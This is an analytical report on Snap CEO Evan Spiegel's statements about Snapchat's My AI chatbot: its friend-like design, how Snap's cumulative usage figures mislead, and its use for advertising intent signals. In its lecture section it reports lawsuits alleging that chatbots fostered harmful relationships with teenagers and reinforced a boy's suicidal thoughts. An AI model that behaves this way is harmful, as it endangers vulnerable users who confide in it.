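# Evan Spiegel's public statements on Snapchat's My AI and on AI companions

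## My AI as someone to talk to: friend, assistant or companion

Evan Spiegel is the co-founder and chief executive of Snap, the American company that makes the messaging app Snapchat. In February 2023, Snap added a chatbot called My AI to the app and placed it among users' conversations with their friends. Since then, Spiegel has talked about My AI and AI chatbots in general to investors, reporters and the US Senate, and on stage at Snap's events. His account of what people do with My AI has shifted. At the launch, he predicted that people would talk to AI every day, in addition to talking to friends and family. At a lecture in Washington, apparently in the second half of 2025, he said that people usually ask My AI general knowledge questions.

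Snapchat began at Stanford University, where Spiegel and his co-founder, Bobby Murphy, lived across the hall from each other. Only Spiegel's mother signed up for one of their early projects, a service to help people get into college. A later project, Peekaboo, became Snapchat, an app for sending photos that disappear after the recipient has seen them. Spiegel told the story in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Snap CEO* (2026), a podcast interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He said social media at the time kept everything for ever and turned it into a contest for likes, so people posted only their pretty moments. The app has since added a map, augmented-reality filters and a video feed, but Spiegel still describes its core as "visual messaging between friends and family".

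In *15 Years at Snap Inc*, a letter to staff, Spiegel (2026) wrote that 971 million people used Snapchat each month in the second quarter of 2026 and 493 million used it every day. The app is best known for its popularity with young people. Sternlicht (2023) reported in *Snapchat is making its ChatGPT-powered A.I. bot available to all users* that 90% of Americans aged 13 to 24 were on Snapchat when My AI reached the general public. But Spiegel has said that more than 80% of users are over 18, according to *Glasses that improve "your own abilities"*, a digest of his recent interviews.

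### The launch and the design

Snap released My AI on 27 February 2023 to members of Snapchat+, its paid subscription. Snap's announcement, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), described the chatbot as an experimental feature running on OpenAI's GPT technology. It suggested asking My AI for birthday gift ideas for a best friend, a plan for a hiking weekend, a dinner recipe or a haiku about cheese. Users could also give it a name. Snap warned them that My AI made things up and told them not to share secrets with it or rely on it for advice.

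My AI looked friendlier in the app than in its small print. The Verge, which interviewed Spiegel for the launch, found it pinned to the top of the Chat tab, above the user's conversations with people. It had a profile page like any other user's and its own Bitmoji, the cartoon avatar that represents a person on Snapchat. Tapping My AI opened a blank chat page with no tips on what to ask. The reporter found it to be little more than a fast mobile version of ChatGPT with tighter limits on what it would answer.

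Less than two months later, on 19 April 2023, Spiegel announced at the Snap Partner Summit, the company's event for partners, developers and press, that everyone would get My AI free. Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023) lists the features added in the wider release. Each user's My AI now had one of thousands of Bitmoji variations, which the user could redesign. Friends in a group chat could type @ and its name to ask it a question on behalf of the group. Users could send it Snaps, the app's photo and video messages, and get a written reply, and subscribers would soon get an AI-generated picture back.

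Most of these features copy something two friends already do on Snapchat. One exception is the small sparkle next to My AI's name in group chats, which marks it as a machine.

The Verge's reporter wrote that My AI's profile page and avatar suggested "another friend inside of Snapchat for you to hang out with". The phrase appears close to Spiegel's quotations in the article and is easy to mistake for one of them, but it is the reporter's own interpretation. Reporters also supplied the terms "social companion", which Sternlicht used to describe My AI in April, and "AI companion", which appears in *Can Snap snap back?*, Platformer's report from the same summit.

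Spiegel's own quoted words that spring were blander. In the keynote he spoke of making conversational AI "useful and enjoyable". On stage with the journalist Kara Swisher he said that Snapchat could be one of the best ways, perhaps the best, "to communicate with AI". He does not call My AI a friend or a companion in these quotations or in the Washington lecture. He came closest in the launch interview, with the comparison to friends and family. His staff letters of September 2025 and September 2026 do not mention My AI by name. The Verge ended its article with a paraphrase of Spiegel's view of the future, in which everybody talks to AI as if it were a person.

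### Companion or assistant

The distinction between an assistant and a companion matters because people worry about them for different reasons. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines an AI companion as a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship. A general assistant answers a question, and the session closes. This distinction is based on design, but people can also turn a chatbot into a companion by the way they use it, whatever its maker intended. A fair test of My AI therefore has to consider both its design and its use.

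By design, My AI meets about half of the companion definition. It has a lasting identity, with a name and a face that the user chose, and a permanent place in the list of people the user talks to. It also has some continuity, because Snap stores the conversations. According to SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*, Snap says that it keeps them until the user deletes them and may use them to personalise the experience. (SOMI is a Dutch non-profit in dispute with Snap over My AI.) But the relationship is not itself a purpose of the product. Every use Snap proposed at the launch was a task with an end. Snap also asked users at the launch not to tell My AI their secrets, which it probably wouldn't have done if the product were meant for confidences.

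In Spiegel's own examples, he uses My AI as an assistant. He told Platformer that he had used it to plan a birthday for his wife, rewrite a wedding speech and think up bedtime stories for his children. But how a chief executive in his thirties with a family uses My AI is a poor guide to how a lonely fourteen-year-old uses it. SOMI imagines a thirteen-year-old who comes home after falling out with a friend, finds My AI in the chat list, asks it something about the weekend and ends up telling it why the day was awful. By the last message, My AI has become a companion for that child that evening, though the product itself hasn't changed.

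How often this happens with My AI is not publicly known. SOMI cites a Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34, in which 23% of the AI users said they sometimes told a chatbot more than they told the person closest to them. The survey covered chatbots in general, not My AI specifically, and left out children under 16.

According to SOMI, the proposed EU KIDS Act would require both AI companions and general conversational bots to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Under such a rule, showing that My AI is an assistant rather than a companion would not help Snap much, because the dispute would be about its name, its avatar and its place at the top of the friends list.

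### Spiegel's case for a chatbot in a messaging app

Spiegel explained his reasons to The Verge. The "big idea" was that people, besides talking to friends and family every day, were "going to talk to AI every day", and Snap was well placed for this "as a messaging service". Being a messaging service is an advantage here only if people will talk to AI in the app where they already message each other, an assumption Spiegel did not state.

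Spiegel's prediction that people would talk to AI every day had some support in February 2023, when ChatGPT was, according to The Verge, the fastest-growing consumer software product in history. But "talk" could describe both asking a chatbot for a recipe each evening and telling it about a divorce. Spiegel's comparison with friends and family fits only the more personal kind of conversation, and My AI launched with instructions written for requests like the recipe.

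He has also grown warier of assuming that people will adopt whatever the industry offers. Fortune (2026) quotes him from a podcast that spring as saying that technology leaders expect people to "just blindly adopt new technology", and that a period of "huge" pushback from society is coming. Kleiner Perkins' *How Snap Plans to Win the AR Race* (2025), the summary of an earlier podcast, reports his argument that technology leaders should pay far more attention to anxiety about AI. These remarks make the prediction look less inevitable, but they don't refute it, since they concern AI at large and people can resent a technology and still use it daily.

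The unstated step is weaker. People have to use Snapchat to reach their friends there, but a chatbot's maker can offer it anywhere, and in 2023 anyone who wanted OpenAI's technology could get it from OpenAI with fewer restrictions. Spiegel himself goes outside Snapchat to use a chatbot. When the moderator in Washington asked him about ChatGPT, he said that it knew his voice "very, very well" and that he loved using it to run simulated focus groups, in which he tests product ideas or ways of phrasing something on an invented audience.

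Snap no longer keeps all its AI inside Snapchat either. In September 2026 it announced an assistant for its new augmented-reality glasses. *Snap introduces a standalone AI assistant, Specs Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) reports that the assistant will also have its own mobile and desktop apps. Snap would have less reason to build those apps if it were convinced that people want their AI among their messages.

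This step in Spiegel's argument does hold in one case, the group chat. Four friends who cannot agree on where to eat can ask My AI without leaving the conversation, which is harder with a chatbot in a separate app. His argument would have been narrower and harder to rebut if he had rested it on this case.

The best objection to the remaining claim, about Snap's position, comes from Spiegel's own theory of why Snapchat succeeded. He set it out in April 2026 in Cheeky Pint's *What comes after smartphones, with Snap CEO Evan Spiegel*, a conversation with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said everyone had told the founders that they could never compete with Facebook's larger network, but they found that the size of the network hardly mattered because people spend most of their time talking to a very small group. One, two or three friends on Snapchat are enough, he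 said, to give a user most of its value.

That explains why people stay on Snapchat, and a chatbot adds nothing to it. My AI is just as good for a user with no friends on the app as for one with fifty. My AI could benefit from users' habit of opening Chat many times a day and from a row at the top of the screen. Both are valuable, but other messaging services have them too, some on a larger scale. In February 2023, Google and Meta had not yet released competing products, which The Verge attributed to such chatbots' tendency to give wrong answers confidently and become manipulative when provoked. Snap's good position was partly due to other companies' caution, which was unlikely to last.

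Spiegel later made a better version of the argument in *14 Years at Snap Inc* (Spiegel, 2025), a letter to staff dated 8 September 2025. He wrote that the underlying technology was becoming a commodity, so the relationship with the customer mattered more. He added that Snapchat was one of the few places where a company could build AI into people's friendships and conversations. In this version, AI is something that people already talking to each other can use together, rather than another party to talk to.

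### The Council on Foreign Relations lecture

The transcript of the Washington lecture, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bernard L. Schwartz Lecture With Evan Spiegel of Snap Inc*, is undated. Its contents place it in the second half of 2025, but the exact day is unconfirmed. Spiegel put Snapchat's monthly audience at about 930 million, compared with 932 million in the September letter, and said that the consumer version of Snap's glasses, planned for 2026, was coming "next year".

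Two passages are relevant to My AI, most of an hour apart. In the first, Spiegel was answering the opening question from the moderator, Hans Nichols of Axios, who asked for the optimistic and pessimistic cases for AI. Spiegel's pessimistic case began with the loss of well-paid jobs, followed by AI in weapons systems. He then said there had already been tragic cases, "if the allegations are true", in which people had suffered serious harm or died because "they've formed a relationship with artificial intelligence chatbots". He called this a very real human impact. He did not name My AI or any other product or company.

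The second passage came near the end, when Tony Pan, an audience member who had joined online, said that My AI was probably the first generative AI that millions of young people had regularly talked with. He asked what Snap had learned about how the next generation uses it. Spiegel said that the findings had not been particularly surprising, that Snap had put many guardrails on the chatbot, and that it was "generally used for general knowledge questions", much as a millennial like Pan might use one. He said it was fun to bring My AI into a group chat to check a fact or find somewhere to go out. Nichols then changed the subject, asking Spiegel for the most embarrassing question he had ever put to ChatGPT.

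Unfortunately, nobody connected the two passages. "Generally" describes most use and leaves the rest open. On a service of Snapchat's size, a small share of users can be a very large number of people, and the first passage was about that small share. Spiegel gave no breakdown by age, although the question was about the young, and no figure for conversations about personal matters. His answer may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how many users have formed the kind of relationship he had described as dangerous earlier in the evening.

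Calling a chatbot an "assistant" doesn't settle whether it is safe, either. SOMI describes two lawsuits of the sort Spiegel seems to have had in mind. In one, a mother alleged that her fourteen-year-old son had developed an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot before his suicide; the companies later agreed to settle. In the other, parents alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced their sixteen-year-old son's suicidal thoughts. Neither case involved My AI, and these are allegations, not findings. But the second concerns a general-purpose chatbot from the company that supplied My AI's first model. If its allegations are right, people can come to serious harm with a product that most of its users treat as a source of information.

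Spiegel's statements since the launch suggest a change of emphasis but not a reversal. People can talk to My AI daily and still use those conversations to ask general knowledge questions. My AI's role as an assistant also dates from the launch, appearing in Snap's list of suggested tasks and in Spiegel's own birthday plans and speeches. He has not withdrawn the 2023 prediction.

The way Spiegel talked about AI and human relationships did change. In 2023 he mentioned talking to AI alongside talking to friends and family. In the letter of September 2025 he promised AI that "enhances your relationships, instead of replacing them", a reassurance he does not seem to have thought necessary at the launch. By the time of the lecture, he was listing relationships with chatbots among the things that could go wrong.

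Some of this is surely due to the audience. A launch interview is meant to make a product sound important, unlike an evening at a foreign-policy institute in Washington. The political climate had also changed. Ten days after the staff letter, US Senator Hawley wrote to Spiegel that AI chatbots posed "a grave harm to children" (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Snap*). Events alone could also explain the shift, because the lawsuits came after My AI's launch. Spiegel has not said which of these explains it.

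In his later statements, Spiegel has not addressed whether a chatbot can properly be one of a person's friends. On Cheeky Pint he talked for most of an hour about messaging, teenagers, screen time and AI coding tools without bringing up My AI or AI companions, though he said it was "absolutely imperative" for young people to learn to use AI tools. In the staff letter of September 2026 he wrote that AI was making real relationships more valuable as the online world filled up with "slop", but he was writing about people and their friends.

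### The chatbot above the friends

A chatbot used as someone to talk to fits poorly with Spiegel's account of Snapchat, which he says exists to bring people closer together. In Washington he argued that friendship protects mental health, and that even a casual friend who checks in once a day can make the difference in getting through a depressive episode. He has repeatedly cited independent studies from the United States, the Netherlands and Australia in Snapchat's favour. On Cheeky Pint he said that they showed a positive impact on wellbeing. In the 2026 letter he was more careful, and wrote of positive associations that "do not prove causation". The studies, as he describes them, concern Snapchat use as a whole. He attributes their results to friendship, but a private conversation with My AI doesn't involve a friend.

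My AI also breaks two of the rules that Spiegel credits for Snapchat's character. The first is that people choose their contacts. When he defended the app in Washington, he pointed out that two people must add each other before they can communicate on it, but Snap pinned My AI to the top of everyone's list without users having to add it. The second, which he dates to 2016 or 2017, is the separation of "social from media". He told Collison that the great mistake of social networks was to mix friends with everything else in a feed. Snapchat avoided this by keeping publishers and creators in a separate part of the app, but Snap placed My AI among users' friends.

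Spiegel has supplied most of a reasonable defence of My AI. Planning a birthday, writing a wedding speech, making up a bedtime story and helping four friends find a restaurant through their group chat all lead back to other people. In uses like these, My AI helps with part of a friendship and leaves the rest to the people in it, which is what the promise to enhance relationships would mean in practice. The defence does not cover the child in SOMI's example, who talks only to the chatbot even though the friend who caused the trouble is listed one row below it on the screen.

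Snap could find out which kind of use is most common by counting how many conversations with My AI take place in group chats, how many take place in private, and how many of the private ones turn to the user's own life. Spiegel has come closest to answering this by saying that My AI is "generally used for general knowledge questions."

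## What Snap's usage figures measure

Most of Snap's published figures on My AI's use count the people who have ever sent it a message, or the messages they have sent. None shows how many people use it now, and none separates private conversations from group ones or personal subjects from general knowledge.

The earliest figure dates from 19 April 2023, when Snap announced the wider release of My AI, which only subscribers had at the time. Snap published a worldwide total in June in *Early Insights on My AI*, a post on its website, and repeated it in its July results (Snap, 2023). Spiegel announced the next total on an earnings call, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *SNAP Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). Snap reported a growth rate in a results release, *First quarter revenue increased 14% year-over-year to $1,363 million* (2025), and a further total in *The Future of Ads Is Conversational*,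 a post introducing a new advertising format.

| Date | Venue | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2023 | Website post on the day of the Partner Summit (Snap) | Snap, unsigned | Subscribers "sending nearly 2 million chat messages per day" |
| June 2023 | Website post (Snap) | Snap, unsigned | "over 150 million people have sent over 10 billion messages to My AI" |
| July 2023 | Second-quarter results (Snap) | Snap, unsigned | "over 150 million people have sent over 10 billion messages" |
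| 24 October 2023 | Third-quarter earnings call (AllMind AI) | Evan Spiegel | "more than 200 million people have sent more than 20 billion messages" |
| April 2025 | First-quarter results (Snap) | Snap, unsigned | "My AI DAUs grew more than 55% year-over-year in the U.S." (DAUs are daily active users) |
| Spring 2026 | Website post for advertisers (Snap) | Snap, unsigned | "over half a billion Snapchatters have messaged My AI since launch" |

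Only the October 2023 statement in the table is Spiegel's. Snap quotes him in both results releases, but those quotes are about advertising, subscriptions and the size of Snapchat's audience, not My AI.

### People who have ever used it

The My AI totals of 150 million, 200 million and half a billion people are all cumulative, meaning they count everyone who has used the feature at least once since launch. For Snapchat as a whole, Snap reports active users, which counts only people who used the app within a set period. In the July 2023 release, Snap defines a daily active user as a registered user who opens the app at least once in 24 hours.

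Snap's 2026 figure of half a billion is a cumulative count of everyone who has ever used My AI, so it would not fall even if they all stopped using it. Someone who sent one message in April 2023 and never went back counts as much as someone who has written to it every night for three years.

The total's growth rate is slightly more informative. My AI reached 150 million people in its first three and a half months. It then gained roughly 11 million new users a month from June to October 2023, and about 10 million a month from then until spring 2026. Over the same three years, Snapchat's monthly audience grew from about 750 million to 956 million, the first-quarter figure Snap (2026) gave investors. Many of My AI's later first-time users may therefore have been new to Snapchat and found the chatbot already in their chat list.

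Expressing the total as a percentage of monthly users can mislead. That August, Fortune (2023) described the 150 million as "one-fifth of Snap's global monthly users". The same calculation for early 2026, half a billion divided by 956 million, gives 52%, and a reader could easily conclude that half of Snapchat's users talk to My AI.

The half billion includes everyone who tried My AI at any time in three years, even if they have since left Snapchat, while the 956 million includes only people who opened the app within a 30-day period. If any of those who tried My AI have left, the share of current users who have tried it must be below 52%. The share who still use it is lower still, by an amount that nobody outside Snap can calculate.

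Two other numbers of about the same size could add to the confusion, though neither is a count of My AI's users. Snapchat had 495 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3* (Hutchinson, 2026). Snap reported in its *Q3 2025 Investor Letter* (2025) that more than 500 million people had used its generative AI Lenses (camera effects).

### Messages per person

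Snap's July 2023 figures average about 67 messages per person, and its October figures average 100. The October average would be the same if 200 million people each sent 100 messages, or if 190 million sent five each and lost interest while the other 10 million sent about 1,900 each, roughly ten a day since the general release. The second case would be much more troubling for anyone worried about dependence, but Snap's totals are consistent with both.

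The rise from 67 to 100 messages per person also doesn't show that people were growing more attached to My AI. Snap counts each person once but keeps adding their messages to the total, so the average rises whenever existing users send enough new messages to more than offset new users, who have sent few.

Snap's count of the first 10 billion messages ran to 11 June, according to a footnote to its June post. People sent the next 10 billion at a rate of between about 75 million and 90 million a day, depending on whether Spiegel's October total ran to the day of the call or to the end of September. Dating the first 10 billion to the July results instead would shorten the interval to about three months and give too high a rate, roughly 110 million a day.

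Users sent nearly all of the first 10 billion messages in the 53 days after Snap began giving My AI to everyone, or almost 190 million a day. Between June and October, the total doubled, but the daily pace fell by at least half. Rounding in Snap's figures can't account for the drop, because at the early pace the October total would have been more than 30 billion. Most likely, a great many people tried a new feature at the top of their screen and then used it less or not at all. The northern summer holidays, when students had no homework to ask about, may also have contributed.

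Paying subscribers hadn't used it very heavily either. On the October call, Snap's finance chief, Derek Andersen, said the number of subscribers had grown by about 60% since the start of the year, from around 3 million by that calculation, to more than 5 million. Subscribers, who had paid for early access to Snapchat's new features, therefore sent My AI less than one message each per day on average in April, when the total was nearly 2 million a day.

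The message counts also set an upper limit on daily use. People sent My AI 75 to 90 million messages on an average day in the summer and early autumn of 2023, so it had at most that many daily users, about a fifth of Snapchat's 406 million. The actual number was lower, because people send several messages at a sitting. If each user sent ten a day, which is only an assumption, My AI had 8 or 9 million daily users, or about 2% of Snapchat's.

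### What Spiegel and Snap have said about regular use

Spiegel made his clearest statement on the subject in reply to Mark Shmulik, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein. In MarketBeat's *Snap Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Shmulik asks whether people were using My AI daily and what they were asking "their AI companions". Spiegel did not use the word "companions" in his reply. He said he did not think My AI was a daily use case yet, and that he hoped it was "really a weekly use case for now", because it had gaps such as a lack of real-time information. He added that improvements to its answers were leading to "higher retention", but gave no number.

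This candid answer fits the slowdown in messages. Eight months earlier, he had predicted that people would talk to AI every day. Minutes earlier on the same call, he had described My AI as one of the most used AI chatbots available. A chatbot that people open once a week can still have a very large audience, but weekly use is much less frequent than the daily conversation someone might have with a friend.

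The April 2025 growth rate is the only figure in the table based on active users. It covers one country and comes without a starting number, so a rise of 55% could be from 1 million daily users to 1.55 million or from 10 million to 15.5 million. The release defines a daily active user of Snapchat but not of My AI, so it is unclear whether someone counts as a user after opening the chat or only after sending something.

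It is still better evidence of regular use than any of the totals, because an active count can fall. Snap's *Q1 2025 Investor Letter* (2025) reports that Snapchat's daily audience in North America fell from 100 million to 99 million over the same year, so the growth almost certainly came from a larger share of American users turning to My AI. The letter credits improvements made with Gemini, Google's AI model, including better understanding of images. That is plausible, but people were also getting more used to chatbots through ChatGPT and its rivals, and Snap published nothing that would separate the two causes.

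On other occasions Snap gave investors no figure for My AI. Spiegel gave none in his opening remarks on the earnings call of 6 February 2024 (Insider Monkey, *Snap Inc. (NYSE:SNAP) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). Snap's *Q2 2025 Investor Letter* (2025) has none, nor do the product updates in the following quarter's letter or the letter for the first quarter of 2026.

Snap did publish active user counts for other features in those letters. In the second quarter of 2025 it reported 175 million monthly players of its games and more than 550 million monthly users of Spotlight, its video feed. By early 2026 the games had 255 million monthly users and the map more than 450 million. Companies tend to publish favorable numbers, so the lack of a monthly figure for My AI is a mild reason to suspect that it would be small compared with these. Snap may also have left it out only because it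 had other things to promote.

### Among the largest chatbots

In July 2023, Snap said it believed that its totals made My AI "among the largest consumer chatbots available today". In October, Spiegel changed "largest" to "most used". Neither Snap nor Spiegel named a rival or explained how to measure size in these statements.

The claim was probably true when Snap made it, because there were still few large chatbots. In November 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said about 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. My AI's 200 million users were a total over eight months, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But My AI received at least 75 million messages a day, which made it a large chatbot by the standards of 2023.

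The claim would be harder to make now. By October 2025, Altman was reporting more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, well above the half-billion people who had ever messaged My AI by the following spring. Snap gave that half-billion total in a 2026 post to advertisers, without ranking My AI against other chatbots.

### Figures that would help to judge companionship

A reader who wanted to know whether people treat My AI as a companion, or depend on it, would need quite different numbers:

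- How many people use My AI each day, worldwide and by country. Snap has given a growth rate for the United States.
- How many of those who try it come back a week or a month later. Spiegel's remark about "higher retention" is the nearest thing to an answer.
- How long conversations last, and especially how long the longest ones are. In the footnotes to its June 2023 post, Snap calls the 10 billion messages "conversations", so even an average length is impossible to work out.
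- How many users are under 18, and whether they use it more than adults do.
- What people talk about, including how often they turn to loneliness, family trouble or their own health.

Snap's June 2023 post lists dozens of popular topics, from pets and football to recipes and skincare, with an estimated number of conversations for each, extrapolated from a sample of messages. The estimates total about 340 million, counting every overlap twice, or a little over 3% of the 10 billion. The list has no entry for personal problems, but such conversations weren't necessarily rare, since Snap chose which topics to show, in a post that also described how My AI could improve advertising. Much of the other 97% may be greetings and follow-up questions. Spiegel's later description of My AI as mainly a source of general knowledge may be right, but the listed topics account for too little of the total to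 confirm it.

These figures don't show how old My AI's users are. Hutchinson cites a Pew Research finding that around 55% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use Snapchat, but that figure is for the app as a whole, and teenagers may be more or less likely than adults to talk to its chatbot.

Snap should be able to work out how many teenagers talk to My AI every day. In April 2023 it announced that My AI would take account of each user's age, based on their date of birth, and that it was preparing a tool to show parents whether and how often their teenagers chatted with My AI. To provide that tool, Snap has to count those teenagers' chats. Publishing the distribution of similar counts for all teenage users, rather than an average, would show how many use My AI daily.

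## My AI in Snap's business strategy

Spiegel told investors in 2023 that users' messages to My AI would show Snap what they wanted, and that Snap could use this knowledge to choose the videos, effects and advertisements it showed them in the rest of the app. He called this an "intent signal".

An intent signal is anything a user says or does that shows what they want to do or buy. Snap can learn something when a user watches a video about a sports car, though that user may be shopping for one or may just like sports cars. It can learn much more when a user asks My AI which used car to buy for $8,000, because that user has named the product and the budget and probably means to buy soon.

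### Snap's position in 2023

Snap badly needed better signals. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2023 was $989 million, down 7% from a year earlier. *From AR to AI, what's going on at Snap?* (Lebow, 2023) described this as the company's first quarterly fall since it went public in 2017. Second-quarter revenue was $1,068 million, down 4% from a year earlier. Snap's share price had fallen from $83.11 in September 2021 to $10.14 when Platformer reported from the Partner Summit in April 2023.

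Part of the trouble came from Apple, which requires apps to get people's permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Someone might see a shoe advertisement on Snapchat and buy a pair on the shop's website an hour later. Without an identifier linking the two events, Snap struggles to prove to the shop that the advertisement worked, and its ranking system doesn't learn who buys shoes.

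Apple was only one cause. In its *Investor Letter Q1 2023* (2023), Snap also blamed the weak economy and its own changes to its advertising system, which had put off some advertisers. Brand advertising, which depends less on tracking individual purchases, fell by 12%, more than the 9% fall in direct-response advertising, which aims at an immediate sale or download.

My AI offered a way around Apple's restrictions because users told it what they wanted within Snap's own app. Platformer wrote at the time that recommendations from the chatbot would let Snap "capture search intent" for advertising that Apple's rules allowed. A Snap employee told Platformer that combining advertising with AI was a large part of the company's sales plans.

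My AI also suited a company whose main product is private messaging. Jasmine Enberg, an analyst whom Lebow quotes, called messaging apps "notoriously difficult to monetize". With My AI, Snap supplies one side of the conversation instead of only carrying messages between friends.

### Spiegel's argument

Snap (2023) held its first-quarter earnings call on 27 April, eight days after announcing that everyone would get My AI. UBS analyst Lloyd Walmsley asked whether the chatbot would provide more signal for advertising or simply keep people in the app. Spiegel answered that the main focus for now was users' experience. He then said "the intent signal we get can be used to improve relevance" of content and augmented-reality effects. Two separate transcripts agree on these words. He did not mention advertising in that sentence, but added that Snap was experimenting with sponsored links.

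Spiegel went further in June, in an interview hosted by *The Wall Street Journal* at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. The newspaper summarised his message in a podcast title, *AI Could Improve Ads on Social Media, Snap CEO Says* (WSJ, 2023). He made his fullest statement on 25 July, in response to a question from Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs during Snap's discussion of its second-quarter results (Snap, 2023). Spiegel said that Snap could now use a "very clear intent signal" to rank content, augmented-reality effects "and, of course, advertising as well".

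Put together, the case for My AI as a business has four steps:

1. People tell My AI what they want.
2. Snap previously had to guess this.
3. Knowing it lets Snap choose better content, effects and advertisements.
4. The benefit is greater than the cost of running My AI.

Spiegel made the first three points himself. The fourth came from Derek Andersen, then Snap's finance chief.

At Cannes, Spiegel gave some counts as evidence that people tell My AI what they want. According to PYMNTS's *Snapchat CEO*, which summarises the Journal's report, users had sent 5 million messages about McDonald's and had "tens of millions of conversations about cars and recommendations about what car to buy". Users had sent 10 billion messages in all, so McDonald's accounted for one in every 2,000 and cars for less than 1%. Not every mention of McDonald's comes from someone who is hungry, since a student may be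 writing an essay on the company.

The argument can still hold when the shares are small. Most people seldom buy a car, and a dealer would pay well to reach them in the week they do. But this step is weaker if, as Spiegel later said, people mostly ask My AI general knowledge questions. A question about the capital of Mongolia, for example, gives advertisers very little information they can use.

Spiegel said on the July call that "we'd have to guess what people were interested in" from what they watched and which advertisements they responded to. He was mostly right, though Snap did have one more direct source, the Conversions API, which advertisers use to send Snap records of what customers do on the advertisers' sites and apps. Advertisers' use of it had doubled in six months, according to the April investor letter. These records are better evidence of what someone will pay for than a remark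 to a chatbot, but a purchase is recorded only after the sale, while My AI could reveal what someone wanted when there was still time to sell them something.

Spiegel described what Snap could do on the third step but gave no measured result. By April, My AI could recommend places and Lenses, which is a modest use of intent within the chatbot. Improving advertisements elsewhere in Snapchat is harder, because Snap's system has to recognise what a user wants from a chat, match it to an advertiser and show the advertisement while the user is still interested. That October, Spiegel hoped people would use My AI weekly. Such infrequent use would give the system few chances to do this, whereas watching videos produces weaker signals all the time.

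### The cost, according to the finance chief

Andersen's remarks are easy to confuse with Spiegel's because one transcript of the April call puts the start of Andersen's answer under Spiegel's name, though the speaker says he is Derek. In that answer, Andersen called My AI "a new input to understanding user interest and intent" and listed it among investments that were "all laser-focused on helping accelerate the top line" (revenue). Spiegel put users' experience first on the same call.

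Snap spent 59 cents per daily user on infrastructure in the first quarter, and Andersen expected this to rise by 8 to 12 cents in the second (Snap, 2023). He said My AI was a "smaller minority portion" of the investment, behind the advertising system and content ranking. In the second quarter, the cost rose to about 70 cents per daily user, or about $280 million across 397 million daily users. Andersen forecast 79 to 84 cents for the third quarter.

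Ross Sandler of Barclays asked in July whether the popularity of My AI was driving the increase. Andersen replied that Snap was spending much less on it than on the other projects and that he was pleased with its "unit economics so far". But he was comparing a cost Snap could measure with what "we think" My AI could contribute to personalisation and revenue. His evidence for My AI was a high volume of conversations, while for the advertising system he could cite results, including a 30% rise in purchases and similar actions that followed from advertisements.

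### Divided purposes

One objection to the commercial case is that some users may treat My AI as a confidant while it collects information used to sell them things. This is often harmless, since a person who asks which car to buy may be glad to see car advertisements. The user's interests and Snap's diverge when the conversation is personal. A fifteen-year-old who tells My AI that she hates her skin has given an intent signal in Spiegel's sense, and an advertisement for acne cream would be relevant. Many parents would still think it wrong to show her one because of what she had said.

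The objection also applies to the chatbot's design. If knowing what users want is valuable, Snap has a financial reason to make My AI good at getting them to reveal it, and people reveal more to something that feels like a friend. This is a reason to watch how Snap changes My AI, but it does not show that Snap designed it for this purpose. The warning at launch not to share secrets is some evidence that it did not.

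Spiegel came closest to replying at Cannes, when he claimed that My AI provides a "privacy-safe intent signal". He did not explain the term in the quoted remarks. On the April call he had used it for tools such as the Conversions API, and in the investor letter Snap used it for ways of overcoming the limits that Apple and others had imposed. Used this way, the term concerns how companies exchange data about people. A user could accept that Snap shares nothing with McDonald's and still object to Snap using a private remark to choose ads.

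His statement that users' experience came first is more relevant, but he qualified it with "right now", and three months later he named advertising as one use of the signal.

A better defence, which Spiegel doesn't seem to have made in these appearances, is that search engines have shown advertisements next to people's queries for decades, and most users accept this in exchange for a free service. Snap also gives My AI away, though it costs money to run. The comparison works well for the question about cars but less well for the girl with acne, because My AI, unlike a search engine, has a name, a cartoon face and a place among her friends.

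### Selling space in Chat

Sponsored links were Snap's first attempt to earn money directly from My AI. These ads appeared in the conversation itself, so they could bring in revenue even if the intent signal was of no use elsewhere in Snapchat. Snap said in its *Q2 2023 Investor Letter* (2023) that it had recently begun early testing of the links. In a passage quoted by Social Media Today, it described them as connecting users with "partners relevant to their conversation in that moment". Someone who asked My AI for dinner ideas might get a link to a restaurant or a delivery service. Snap does not appear to have published what the links earned.

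In November 2025, Snap announced that Perplexity, an AI search company, would pay it $400 million in cash and shares over one year to put Perplexity's answer engine into Snapchat's Chat from early 2026. The agreement has since ended.

Under the plan, Perplexity was to pay for access to Snapchat's users, whether or not Snap learned anything from their questions. Perplexity's answer engine also specialises in general knowledge questions, My AI's most common use, so the deal would have put a competing chatbot in Chat.

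In April 2026, Snap announced AI Sponsored Snaps. Ordinary Sponsored Snaps are advertisements that arrive in Chat as messages. The new format lets brands put their own AI agents there to answer users' questions and make recommendations. The credit-reporting company Experian was to be the first trial partner, with an agent that discusses credit and managing money. The announcement quotes Snap's chief business officer, Ajit Mohan, but not Spiegel. Mohan called conversation "the most valuable real estate in advertising".

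My AI has a different role in this announcement from the one Spiegel gave it in 2023. Snap cites the half a billion people who have ever messaged My AI as proof that users welcome AI in their conversations, and doesn't mention what it has learned from their messages. The figure is weak evidence because it counts everyone who has ever messaged My AI, including those who tried it only once. Users may also be less interested in chatting with a credit bureau than in asking My AI for a recipe.

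AI Sponsored Snaps partly ease the problem of divided purposes, because a user who writes to Experian's agent can tell which company wants their business if Snap labels the agent clearly. But the agent still appears in the part of the app that people open to talk to friends. Steve Hartmann, Experian's head of integrated marketing, said it would reach them "right where they already feel comfortable".

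### Looking for an effect on revenue

Snap's revenue did recover, rising 16% year over year in the second quarter of 2024, according to Snap's *Second quarter revenue increased 16% year-over-year to $1,237 million*. The Information (2025) reported that growth then slowed to 9% in the second quarter of 2025. Growth picked up to 19% in the same quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 14% to $1.72 billion and Snap made a net profit of $56 million, according to Telecompaper's *Snap moves to net profit in Q3* (2026).

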